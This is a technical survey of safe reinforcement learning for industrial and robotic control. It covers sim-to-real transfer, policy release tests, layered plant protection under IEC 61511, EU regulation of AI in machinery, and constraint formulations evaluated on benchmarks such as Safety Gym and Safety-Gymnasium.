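### Why a trained policy fails on the real machine

The sim-to-real gap for a policy π is the difference in return between the simulator and the machine, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey of its causes, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that policies can score well simply by exploiting modelling errors. Training makes this likely, because it rewards whatever raises the simulated return. If a simulated chiller can restart instantly without wear, a policy may save power by switching it on and off all day.

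Simulated sensors and actuators also differ from real ones. Simulators often model sensor noise as independent random errors of fixed size, while real errors can persist from one reading to the next and vary with temperature. Many simulated motors respond instantly and in proportion to the command, but real motors have delays and dead zones, and manufacturers often build in filters that the user cannot inspect. Simulators may also leave out safety equipment. If the plant has an interlock that blocks a restart for ten minutes and the simulator does not, the policy has never learned what to do while it waits.

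Parts also wear, and heat alters how motors and sensors perform, so a simulator that matched the plant at release can later become inaccurate.

Engineers can narrow the gap by fitting the simulator to measurements, or by training a network to correct its remaining errors. The simulator need not be perfect, since a robust policy can tolerate some error. But the general procedure described by Aljalbout and colleagues ends with evaluating the policy on the real machine, adjusting the simulator and training again. Engineers therefore still use trial and error on the machine, but they test whole policies instead of single actions. They need far fewer trials, though each one may run a bad policy for hours.

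### Judging a policy before release

Engineers can guard against a bad policy by evaluating it before connecting it to the machine. If they use a simulator, they can test it by replaying recorded actions and comparing the simulated states with the recorded ones. A large error is a clear sign that the simulator is inaccurate, but a small error is weaker evidence that it is accurate, because the comparison covers only the states and actions that the old controller produced.

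Importance sampling estimates a new policy's return directly from the records. It multiplies the return of each recorded run by the product, over all its steps, of

π(a|s) / π_b(a|s),

where π_b is the policy that produced the records. Runs that the new policy would favour count for more. Suppose that at every step the new policy always takes an action that the old one took half the time. An hour has 12 steps, so only one recorded hour in 2¹², or 4,096, matches the new policy throughout, and that hour gets a weight of 4,096. A full year of records contains about two such hours, and the whole estimate depends on them. For a full day of 288 steps, the chance of finding even one match is negligible.

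Levine and colleagues conclude that such estimates suit policies that differ only slightly from the old one. Many industrial controllers also make no random choices. If the old controller never took an action in a given state, the denominator is zero and the records cannot be used to evaluate that action. Learned value estimates avoid the multiplication, but they can overrate unrecorded actions, as Q-learning does.

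### Loon's balloons

Loon, an Alphabet company, flew balloons that provided internet access from the stratosphere. A balloon could control only its height, so it steered by finding a height at which the wind blew in a useful direction. The controller could measure the wind only where the balloon was or had been, and forecasts were not always accurate. Flights often lasted hundreds of days.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google AI replaced StationSeeker, Loon's hand-built balloon controller, with a policy trained on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer, and the team published the technical details in *Nature* at the same time. The training used a form of Q-learning that predicts a range of possible returns instead of only the average. The finished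 network ran inside a safety assurance layer, but Candido does not explain what the layer checked.

In July 2019, the team flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker. They mainly wanted to learn whether the sim-to-real gap would rule out the approach. Neither balloon needed human intervention, and the learned controller kept its balloon closer to a measuring device on the ground throughout the test.

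A longer test over the Pacific used a newer controller at a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The goal was to stay within 50 km of a fixed point. Over 39 days, the learned controller flew a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 hours, an average of about three balloons in the air at a time. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker tended to rush towards the target, overshoot and turn back, while the learned controller drifted more passively within the permitted area. Loon then used the learned controller in normal operations until the company closed in 2021. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) later presented a public benchmark that followed from this work.

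This is good evidence that a policy trained entirely in simulation can work for long periods on real equipment, even though the account comes from the company. The problem suited the method. Loon had a decade of flight experience and its own simulator, and its engineers could fly the old and new controllers side by side. A balloon that drifted out of range interrupted some service but could often return. A chemical plant, by contrast, usually has only one reactor of each kind, and a bad policy might damage it during the comparison.

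### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a formal test for deciding whether to release a trained policy. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which states how likely various levels of sensor noise, delay and drift are, how often the policy may fail, and which fallback controller to use. The method then works as follows:

1. Simulate the policy under selected conditions and score each run. The score falls with the rate of limit violations, the severity of the worst cases and the time taken to recover. A run with a score below 0.8 counts as a failure.
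2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. Choose the next conditions to test by favouring those with a predicted score near 0.8, high uncertainty and a high probability under the contract.
3. Use a neural network to turn the results into an estimated failure probability p.
4. Add a margin q, based on how badly the network underestimated risk for about 500 other policies.
5. Release the policy if p + q is at most 5%, and reject it if p alone exceeds 5%. Otherwise, abstain and use the fallback controller.

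Testing near the boundary between success and failure saves effort, because runs under very easy or very hard conditions give little information about where the policy stops being safe. To calculate q, Jang and colleagues measure the true failure rate of each of the other policies in fresh simulations. A policy that meets the 5% limit gets an error of 0, and one that exceeds it gets 1 − p. With 500 policies, q is the 451st smallest error. The margin is therefore small only if about 90% of these policies are either safe or rated almost certain to fail.

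The theorem guarantees that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and released is at most 10%. The share of released policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the method assessed 100 policies and released 20, of which 8 were unsafe, it would meet the guarantee even though 40% of the released policies were unsafe. The theorem also assumes that the new policy comes from the same process as the 500 others, so training many policies and submitting only the most promising one would invalidate the guarantee.

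Jang and colleagues tested the method on a digital twin (a detailed simulator matched to a particular plant) of a papermaking process and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 possible disturbances. On average, 4.4% of the released policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The method gave a definite answer, either release or reject, for 88.6% of policies. Its boundary search took 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 320 for the competing method. The 152 runs don't include the simulations needed to set the margin, which total 250,000 (500 runs for each of 500 policies).

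Abstaining did not guarantee safe operation either, because the fallback could also fail. In the same comparison, the failure figure was 11.2% for a cautious form of MPC and 22.3% for PID control. Because the score is a weighted sum, a run can break a limit for part of the time and still count as a success, so the certificate does not establish that a policy meets a hard limit.

All these results come from simulation, and Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe releases rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. They recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode, where it calculates actions that nobody carries out. This can reveal absurd commands but not how the plant would have responded to them.

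### What freezing leaves unsolved

Freezing a policy stops random experiments on the machine, but the policy can still be wrong, and it will repeat any mistake. For example, a frozen policy that handles hot afternoons badly can trip a chiller on every one until someone intervenes. A policy that was still learning could use the first few trips to improve.

A frozen network can still adjust to some changes if it has a memory. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, their policy succeeded in 91% of trials without further training. A cooling policy might infer from recent temperatures that a chiller has fouled and compensate, provided its training included fouled chillers. It would not be prepared in this way for faults left out of the simulation.

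Engineers can retrain the policy as new records arrive, but a frozen policy without random moves always takes the same action in the same situation, so its records contain few alternatives to learn from. Levine and colleagues describe a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts and still improved considerably with further practice on the real machine. For biological batch processes, Bloor and colleagues describe a policy that trains first in an approximate model and then keeps learning as it runs, which helped it outperform a form of MPC when the model was inaccurate. On a live plant, this continued learning would bring back exploration, and the policy would again need a safety filter or a certified range of settings.

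## Surrounding the learner with independent protection: the practice of industrial safety engineering

Safety filters, certified settings and training off the machine all aim to make the learned controller's actions trustworthy. Plant engineers instead assume that any controller, learned or not, will sometimes fail, so they guarantee safety with equipment that does not depend on the controller. On a chiller, for example, a pressure switch cuts power to the compressor when the refrigerant pressure gets too high, whether the compressor is controlled by a PID loop, a neural network or a human operator.

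Independent protection makes safety much easier to demonstrate. Suppose a company will accept at most one burst reactor in 100,000 years. Showing from experience, with 95% confidence, that the controller alone meets this target would take about 300,000 years of operation without a failure. Suppose instead that separate equipment stops all but 1 in 100,000 of the controller's failures from bursting the reactor. The controller could then fail as often as once a year, and three years without a failure would show this with the same confidence.

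IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires this pessimism. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) unless they have built it to the standard's requirements.

### Layers of protection in a process plant

Consider a reactor whose contents give off heat, which cooling water carries away. If the cooling fails, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, and the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. A typical plant has several layers of protection against this:

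- The control system holds the reactor at 80 °C by adjusting the flow of cooling water. A learned controller would work at this level.
- At 90 °C, an alarm sounds and an operator opens a standby water line.
- At 100 °C, the safety-instrumented system shuts off the feed of chemicals. It is an interlock with its own sensor, logic unit and valve.
- At 10 bar, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the vessel into a catch tank, without any electronics.

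IEC 61511 grades safety-instrumented functions by how often they fail on demand, meaning when the plant needs them. At safety integrity level 1, a function fails on 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

These ratings depend on regular testing, because a valve that has stood open for two years may have stuck without anyone noticing. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and engineers test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the valve is not working 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. Testing every two years would double that to 2%.

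### How the layers multiply

Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the frequency of the initial failure by the chance that each layer also fails. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Event | Figure |
|---|---|
| Control system lets the reactor overheat | 0.1 per year |
| Operator does not respond to the alarm in time | 0.1 |
| Safety-instrumented system fails | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 |
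| Reactor bursts | 0.000001 per year |

The resulting rate is one burst in a million years, a tenth of the company's target rate, and no single layer had to be more than 99% reliable to achieve it.

The burst frequency is still proportional to how often the controller fails. The epsilon-greedy controller in the earlier cooling example caused about one trip a week. A reactor controller that failed as often would raise the burst frequency to 52 × 0.00001 per year, or about once in 1,900 years, which is 52 times the target. Even this estimate is doubtful, because IEC 61511 rates a safety function by its failures per demand only if demands come no more than once a year, and here the safety-instrumented system would have to act about five times a year. Independent layers therefore do not make it acceptable to explore freely on a live plant.

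### How a shared sensor breaks the multiplication

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the control system, the alarm and the safety-instrumented system all use one temperature sensor, and once in 50 years it sticks just below 80 °C. The control system keeps reducing the cooling to raise the reading. The alarm stays silent and the feed stays on, because the reading never reaches 90 °C. Only the relief valve is left, so the reactor bursts 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years, which is 200 times as often as originally estimated.

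Giving the safety-instrumented system its own sensor cuts this contribution to 0.000002 per year. But if both sensors are the same model and sit in the same pipe, one deposit may coat both. If 5% of sensor faults affect both sensors, these shared faults alone cause 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001 bursts per year, which equals the whole target.

A learned controller and its safety filter can share more than sensors. If engineers build the filter from the same simulator they used to train the policy, anything missing from that simulator can cause both to fail. The filter may still prevent many failures, but engineers should not count it as an independent layer in the risk calculation.

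### Measures around a learned controller

Engineers also put simpler checks directly around the learned controller, so that the separate safety system rarely has to act. Google did this with its data-centre cooling system, and operators of tokamaks (magnetic fusion machines) keep machine-protection systems around experimental controllers.

Software can first check the measurements and reject a reading that is physically impossible, has not changed for an hour, or differs too much from those of nearby sensors. If three sensors give the inlet air as 25.9, 26.1 and 4.0 °C, their average is 18.7 °C, and a controller using it would cut the cooling. The controller can use the middle value, 25.9 °C, instead, because the faulty sensor hardly affects it. Software can also flag any state outside the range covered in training.

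On the output side, fixed limits might keep the chilled-water setting between 6 and 12 °C and let it rise by at most 0.5 °C per five-minute step. A faulty command to jump from 7 to 12 °C would then take 50 minutes to carry out, which gives operators time to notice. The rate limit should usually apply only to increases, because the controller may need to lower the setting quickly to add cooling. Unlike a safety filter, these limits need no model of the plant, but they treat each setting separately, so they can miss a dangerous combination of settings that are each within range.

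A watchdog is a separate timer that must receive a signal from the controller at regular intervals. If two signals in a row fail to arrive, the watchdog switches to the fallback controller. It detects a program that has crashed, but not one that sends bad commands on time.

When the fallback controller takes over, it should start from the current settings, because a sudden jump could cause the trip that the handover was meant to prevent. It should then keep control for a minimum period, such as an hour, to avoid the rapid switching that Oh and colleagues warn about. It also has to take over early enough for the system to recover. In the earlier example, where the standby chiller needs fifteen minutes to start, a handover at 26.9 °C would be too late.

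On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to decide in advance what level of performance or safety should trigger a return to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend testing on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then on the plant.

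A human override is the last of these measures, but it depends on someone noticing the problem in time and knowing what to do. CISA and its partners warn that problems with an AI system in direct control can escalate before operators notice them. Operators who rely on such a system may also lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

Most of these checks run on the plant's ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protection layer in that system, however many checks the layer contains.

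### Advice before direct control

A cautious operator can start by letting the learned controller only give advice, which a person accepts or rejects. The agencies recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment without a human in the loop. Advice-only operation also has a security advantage. Direct control requires a connection from the AI system back into the plant, but an advice-only system can receive plant data through a one-way connection, so an attacker who breaks into it has no direct path to the valves.

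Unlike shadow mode, advice-only operation shows how the plant responds to some of the controller's proposals. But operators will tend to accept the proposals that look sensible, so a good record with advice doesn't establish that the controller is safe alone. Reviewing 288 proposals a day from a cooling controller would also take almost ten hours at two minutes each, so the operator would either stop checking carefully or ask for fewer proposals. Advice-only operation suits decisions made a few times a day, such as which chillers to run, better than continuous adjustments.

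### Standards for AI and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, covers three ways in which AI can be involved:

- AI works inside a safety function.
- Conventional safety functions protect equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers use AI to design safety functions.

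Plant engineers favour the middle arrangement. BSI, the British standards body, lists the ISO/IEC report as current, but the report contains guidance rather than requirements. The certification company Nemko describes a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, as forthcoming.

The agencies' December 2025 guidance observes that existing international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The guidance creates no legal duties.

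### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. A learned controller that saves energy beside a conventional safety system would not fall into this category merely because it learns. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. A correction listed by IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, moved the date from 14 January.

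The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, and keep technical documentation. The system must record events automatically, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. These duties were to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and changed how the law treats machinery.

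| Date | What applies from or by then |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for safety components of critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components of certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act duties for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

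The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to those in the AI Act. Eurogip, a French occupational risk organisation, says manufacturers should then not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already in service when the duties start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption does not specify whether new network weights count as a design change, so a controller retrained every year might not stay exempt.

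Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of the Act, which exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Training in a simulator is therefore exempt, while a trial on a live plant may not be. The Act also defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that wants its controller to keep learning in service thus has a reason to specify in advance what may change.

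### Does a learned controller count as a safety component?

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, lists three conditions a system must meet to fall into the critical-infrastructure category. It must be a safety component; it must serve critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity; and its operator must be an organisation the authorities have designated a "critical entity". A reactor controller at an ordinary chemical plant would not meet the second condition, though it might still come under product law.

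The July 2026 amendment also excludes systems used solely for certain purposes, including non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless a failure of the system would endanger health and safety. A learned controller used only to save energy could still cause an accident. The amendment does not specify whether to judge that danger on the assumption that the plant's other protective layers are working.

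The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give some weight to independent protection. In its examples, the Commission classes a maintenance-prediction tool for gas pipelines as not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. It treats a tool that forecasts electricity demand similarly, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. Neither tool gives commands to equipment, whereas a system that adjusts traffic lights does, and the draft treats that system as high-risk. The draft also predates the amendment. A learned controller that directly sets pressures in a gas network could plausibly be classed either way.

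### What the layers do not prevent

Protection layers cover only the hazards that engineers have listed. Teams usually make the list by going through the plant pipe by pipe and asking what would happen if something went wrong, such as too much flow, too little flow or reversed flow. They draw on experience of how the plant normally runs, but a learned controller may run it in ways that no operator has tried. CISA and its partners consider new failure states inevitable when operators add AI to a plant, and ask operators to update their safety procedures to cover them. Engineers would also need to repeat the hazard study after retraining if the new policy runs the plant differently.

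Frequent trips are expensive. If a trip costs $200,000 in spoiled product and lost production, and the learned controller saves $1,000 a day, two extra trips a year would more than cancel the savings. Restarting a process plant is also hazardous, so even a trip that prevents an accident introduces some risk.

A learned controller may cause more trips because it optimises well. If the reactor yields more at 88 °C than at 80 °C, the policy will tend to run it at 88 °C. A 3 °C disturbance that nobody used to notice then sets off the 90 °C alarm. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and add to their workload. If operators began to miss half of all alarms instead of a tenth, the burst frequency in the example would rise fivefold.

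Faulty sensors in the safety system can cause trips as well. If three sensors each give a false high reading once in ten years, a system that acts on any one of them will trip falsely about three times in ten years. Requiring two of the three to agree prevents most of these trips, and a single dead sensor still cannot disable the protection. This requirement does not prevent trips when the controller actually pushes the plant to its limits.

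Some plants also have no safe state to shut down to. Stopping all the chillers that cool a server room protects their compressors but lets the room overheat. Such a plant needs a fallback controller that can keep it running, in addition to an interlock on each machine.

Finally, the protection layers do not prevent poor operation within the limits. A timer that enforces at least ten minutes between compressor starts still permits up to 144 starts a day, which could wear out the machine without causing a trip. A reactor held 3 °C from its ideal temperature may produce unsaleable product for a month while every safety device works correctly. Engineers can track such losses and switch the controller off when the losses grow too large. To make the controller avoid them, engineers have to include wear or spoiled product in the learning problem, either in the reward or as a separate constraint.

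## Is a limit on average harm enough? Safety Gym and its successors

A designer who treats wear or overheating as a separate constraint still has to choose between limiting its average and forbidding it at every step. Most research limits the average, and Kushwaha and colleagues assume such a limit in most of their 2026 survey.

Suppose a robot works in episodes of 1,000 steps and is allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A controller meets this limit exactly if it is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, or if it is safe in 39 of every 40 episodes and unsafe throughout the other. Whether the two behaviors are equally good depends on what an unsafe step does to the machine.

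### When an average is the right measure

If every unsafe step wears a bearing by the same amount, two controllers with the same average rate of unsafe steps do the same damage in the long run. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a factory where faster production wears out the machines. The designer caps the expected maintenance cost rather than forbidding wear, which would mean stopping production.

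Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should adopt constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. They observe that most kinds of harm have a level below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that level, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing the agent to give up reward for further reductions.

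Oh and colleagues object that a limit on average harm still permits rare catastrophes in individual runs. Engineers usually specify the conditions under which a certain failure must never happen, and a limit on the average cannot guarantee that for any single run. Kushwaha and colleagues note, for example, that exceeding the pressure limit in a chemical plant even once may cause an explosion.

The two positions mostly concern different harms. A limit on average harm suits damage that grows in proportion to the number of unsafe steps, but not damage that is complete after the first one. Server-room temperature lies between the two. Thirty separate five-minute steps above 27 °C may do no harm, while thirty in a row (two and a half hours) may shut the servers down, yet both count as 30 unsafe steps.

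A better cost function can fix part of this. If the first hot step in a run has a cost of 1, the second a cost of 2, and so on, thirty isolated hot steps still total 30, but thirty consecutive ones total 465. The controller's input then has to include how long the room has been hot, and the designer has to know how damage grows with time.

### Stricter kinds of limit

Besides the hard limit, several others take account of how harm is spread across episodes:

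- A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode. In symbols, P(total cost ≥ C) ≤ δ.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total cost in the worst few per cent of episodes, and the designer limits that figure.
- A limit on every state requires the expected cost of the policy's next action to stay below a threshold wherever the machine is. The controller cannot make up for recklessness in one state with caution in another.

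The table applies some of these measures to the two controllers above.

| Measure | Unsafe throughout one episode in 40 | Unsafe for 25 steps in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of at least one unsafe step | 2.5% | 100% |
| Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes (CVaR) | 500 | 25 |

The first controller satisfies a chance constraint that allows an unsafe step in at most 5% of episodes, but the second does not. Only the second satisfies a CVaR limit of 100, and neither satisfies a hard limit. The chance constraint also gives a controller no incentive to recover quickly after the first unsafe step, because the episode already counts as a failure.

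A designer can also turn an average limit into a hard one by setting it to zero. Harm is never negative, so if it averages zero, violations have zero probability. Oh and colleagues describe their own hard limit as this extreme case. But no policy can then stay strictly below the limit, and the zero-gap theorem and the log-barrier method both require a policy that does.

A less extreme option is to set a very low limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode. The chance that an episode contains an unsafe step cannot exceed this average, so a limit of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. This is 500 times stricter than a limit of 25, and it can be stricter than necessary. If each failure lasts 20 steps, the limit allows failure in only one episode in 400, although the original requirement allowed one in 20.

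### Probability limits on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended a training method to cover chance constraints, such as staying inside a safe set for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Let V be the amount by which a policy's chance of an unsafe episode exceeds δ, so that V is negative when the policy has room to spare. Each update moves the network's parameters in a direction ξ, chosen to be as close as possible to the direction that improves reward fastest, subject to

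αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

The term ∇V·ξ measures how fast the update raises the risk, and α and β are positive constants. A policy within its limit may become riskier only in proportion to how far it is below the limit, while one over the limit must become safer. A control barrier function similarly restrains a machine near the edge of its safe set.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than a certain margin. The margin depends on bias in the learning algorithm's estimates and on the number of simulated episodes per update. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates no larger than 1, a sampling error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, their formula requires about 35 billion episodes per update. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions on the number of episodes or step size,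 and that they have no tight estimate of the bias.

Mestres and colleagues also did not train on the chance constraint itself, because it tended to stall learning. This is probably because the signal is sparse, since an episode with one unsafe step counts the same as an episode with 400. They instead used a small average-cost limit of the kind described above, plus an extra cost for approaching the edge of the safe set.

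They prove that this replacement implies the chance constraint exactly when costs are undiscounted. Discounting worked better in practice, but it weakens the guarantee. An episode on their humanoid lasted 10 seconds, or 500 steps. If γ were 0.99, the bound on the chance of failure would be about 30 times δ, so a δ of 5% would give a bound of 150%, which guarantees nothing. The designer can restore the guarantee by tightening the limit, but this reduces reward somewhat.

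The team trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl. While squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground. In all three tasks, the method produced fewer violations than ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm with no safety limit). On the squatting task, the method was safer than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It also earned more reward than CPO and about as much as the Lagrangian version.

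However, PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as the new method. Mestres and colleagues reply that the right penalty varies greatly between tasks and is hard to choose in advance. In a second experiment, a simulated Crazyflie drone had to reach changing targets while some obstacles moved towards it. PPO with safety penalties traded safety for reward, and larger penalties made training unstable.

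The finished policies then ran on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. This is good evidence that the policies transfer to hardware, but the evidence about safety during training comes entirely from simulation.

### Safety Gym

Before 2019, researchers tested safe learning on different tasks and counted violations in different ways. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym as a common test. OpenAI announced it in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train.

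The benchmark has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat surface and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, so even driving straight requires coordinating them. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the highlighted button among several, and pushing a box to a goal. After each success, a new target appears.

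Five kinds of object or area can incur a cost:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter.
- Vases are fragile blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Gremlins are moving objects.
- Buttons incur a cost when the robot presses the wrong one.

Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which gives 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

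In the published experiments, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues leave the cost limit to the designer and recommend three measures: the final policy's return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 per episode, the average cost of a training episode is within the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

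The cost rate includes harm done while the robot was learning, which the other two measures leave out. But it also depends on how long training lasts. If a learner has 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none in the next nine million, its cost rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although the total harm is unchanged. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that a learner whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

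They tested PPO and the older algorithm TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), each with and without a Lagrange multiplier, as well as CPO. The table shows averages over three training runs in each of the 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1. Excess cost is how far the final policy exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
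| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost at least two-thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but left more than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, so they judged CPO the worse method. The result surprised them, as CPO had performed better in its original 2017 experiments. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers.

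The Lagrangian learners still incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost during training (last column). Some of that cost was within the limit, but a final policy with almost no cost above the limit does not imply that training was almost harmless.

### Safety-Gymnasium and other successors

These scores are now seven years old, and later benchmarks have changed both the software and the tasks. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers compare reinforcement learning with conventional control. It can give a controller the equations of the system, and it can repeatably disturb the commands, the measurements and the robot's mass properties. This is closer than Safety Gym to the choice an engineer faces, because a plant always has a conventional alternative. *GUARD* (2023) extended Safety Gym and aimed to bring more existing algorithms onto one platform.

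Safety Gym's link to its physics engine lost support after 2021, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced it. *Safety-Gymnasium* also added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", tasks with speed limits, camera-only tasks, tasks for several agents, and a pair of robot hands with limits on their finger joints. A companion library contains 16 safe-learning algorithms.

They published scores for eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks, with a cost limit of 25. For four of these algorithms, the table shows the number of tasks on which each met the limit. The last column gives average reward on the navigation tasks, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

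| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within limit (of 20) | Speed tasks within limit (of 6) | Navigation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 | 0.36 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 9 | 6 | 0.30 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 | 0.67 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on at least as many navigation tasks as any of the eight algorithms, but it still broke the limit on six. On one task, in which the racing car has to press buttons, all eight broke the limit and none earned more than 2% of PPO's reward.

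An algorithm can meet a cost limit on average across tasks and still far exceed it on one of them. Ji and colleagues report that every safe-learning algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the speed tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost did average 0.98 times the limit across the six tasks, but it was 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid.

The benchmark gives mixed evidence in the dispute over PID multipliers. Ji and colleagues found that the PID version spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did, which supports the claim by Stooke and colleagues that PID terms damp oscillation. However, the PID version's finished policies met the limit on fewer navigation tasks than PPO-Lagrangian's did.

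Later results are hard to compare with these scores because researchers often alter the tasks. For example, *SafeDreamer* (2023) used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks but rearranged the cameras to also show the view behind the robot, and changed the measurements the learner receives. Researchers also still use the older benchmark, Safety Gym. Vignola and colleagues tested their 2026 method on it, and they list limits on every state as future work.

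Benchmarks closer to industry include RL4F, for fusion control, and the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, which Jang and colleagues used to test their release rule. In navigation benchmarks, by contrast, a robot that does nothing normally incurs little cost.

### Zero violations with a car that can stop

The strongest safety result on Safety-Gymnasium tasks comes from filtering. Oh and colleagues used the Car robot on two tasks. In Goal, it had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. The pillars and walls stayed in the same place, unlike in the original Safety Gym.

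They compared two filters against CPO and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic had no explicit limit, but an episode ended as soon as the car broke a rule, so the learner lost all later reward. They trained each method five times.

Neither filter lowered the final reward. The predictive filter recorded no violations. The other filter used a neural network to classify the current state as safe or unsafe, and the network's errors let some violations through, though fewer than with CPO or unfiltered soft actor-critic. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered soft actor-critic had the most on Circle.

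On Circle, the learner with the predictive filter also learned faster and ended with a higher reward than any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because driving faster brings the car closer to the wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes many episodes on crashes. On Goal, where the direct route is often clear, the filter made less difference to learning speed.

This is good evidence that a hard limit need not reduce reward. It is weaker evidence that filtering beats constrained learning in general, because CPO was designed to keep cost within a budget rather than at zero, and needed far more steps to converge than it was given in the comparison. With more training, CPO matched the other methods' reward on Goal.

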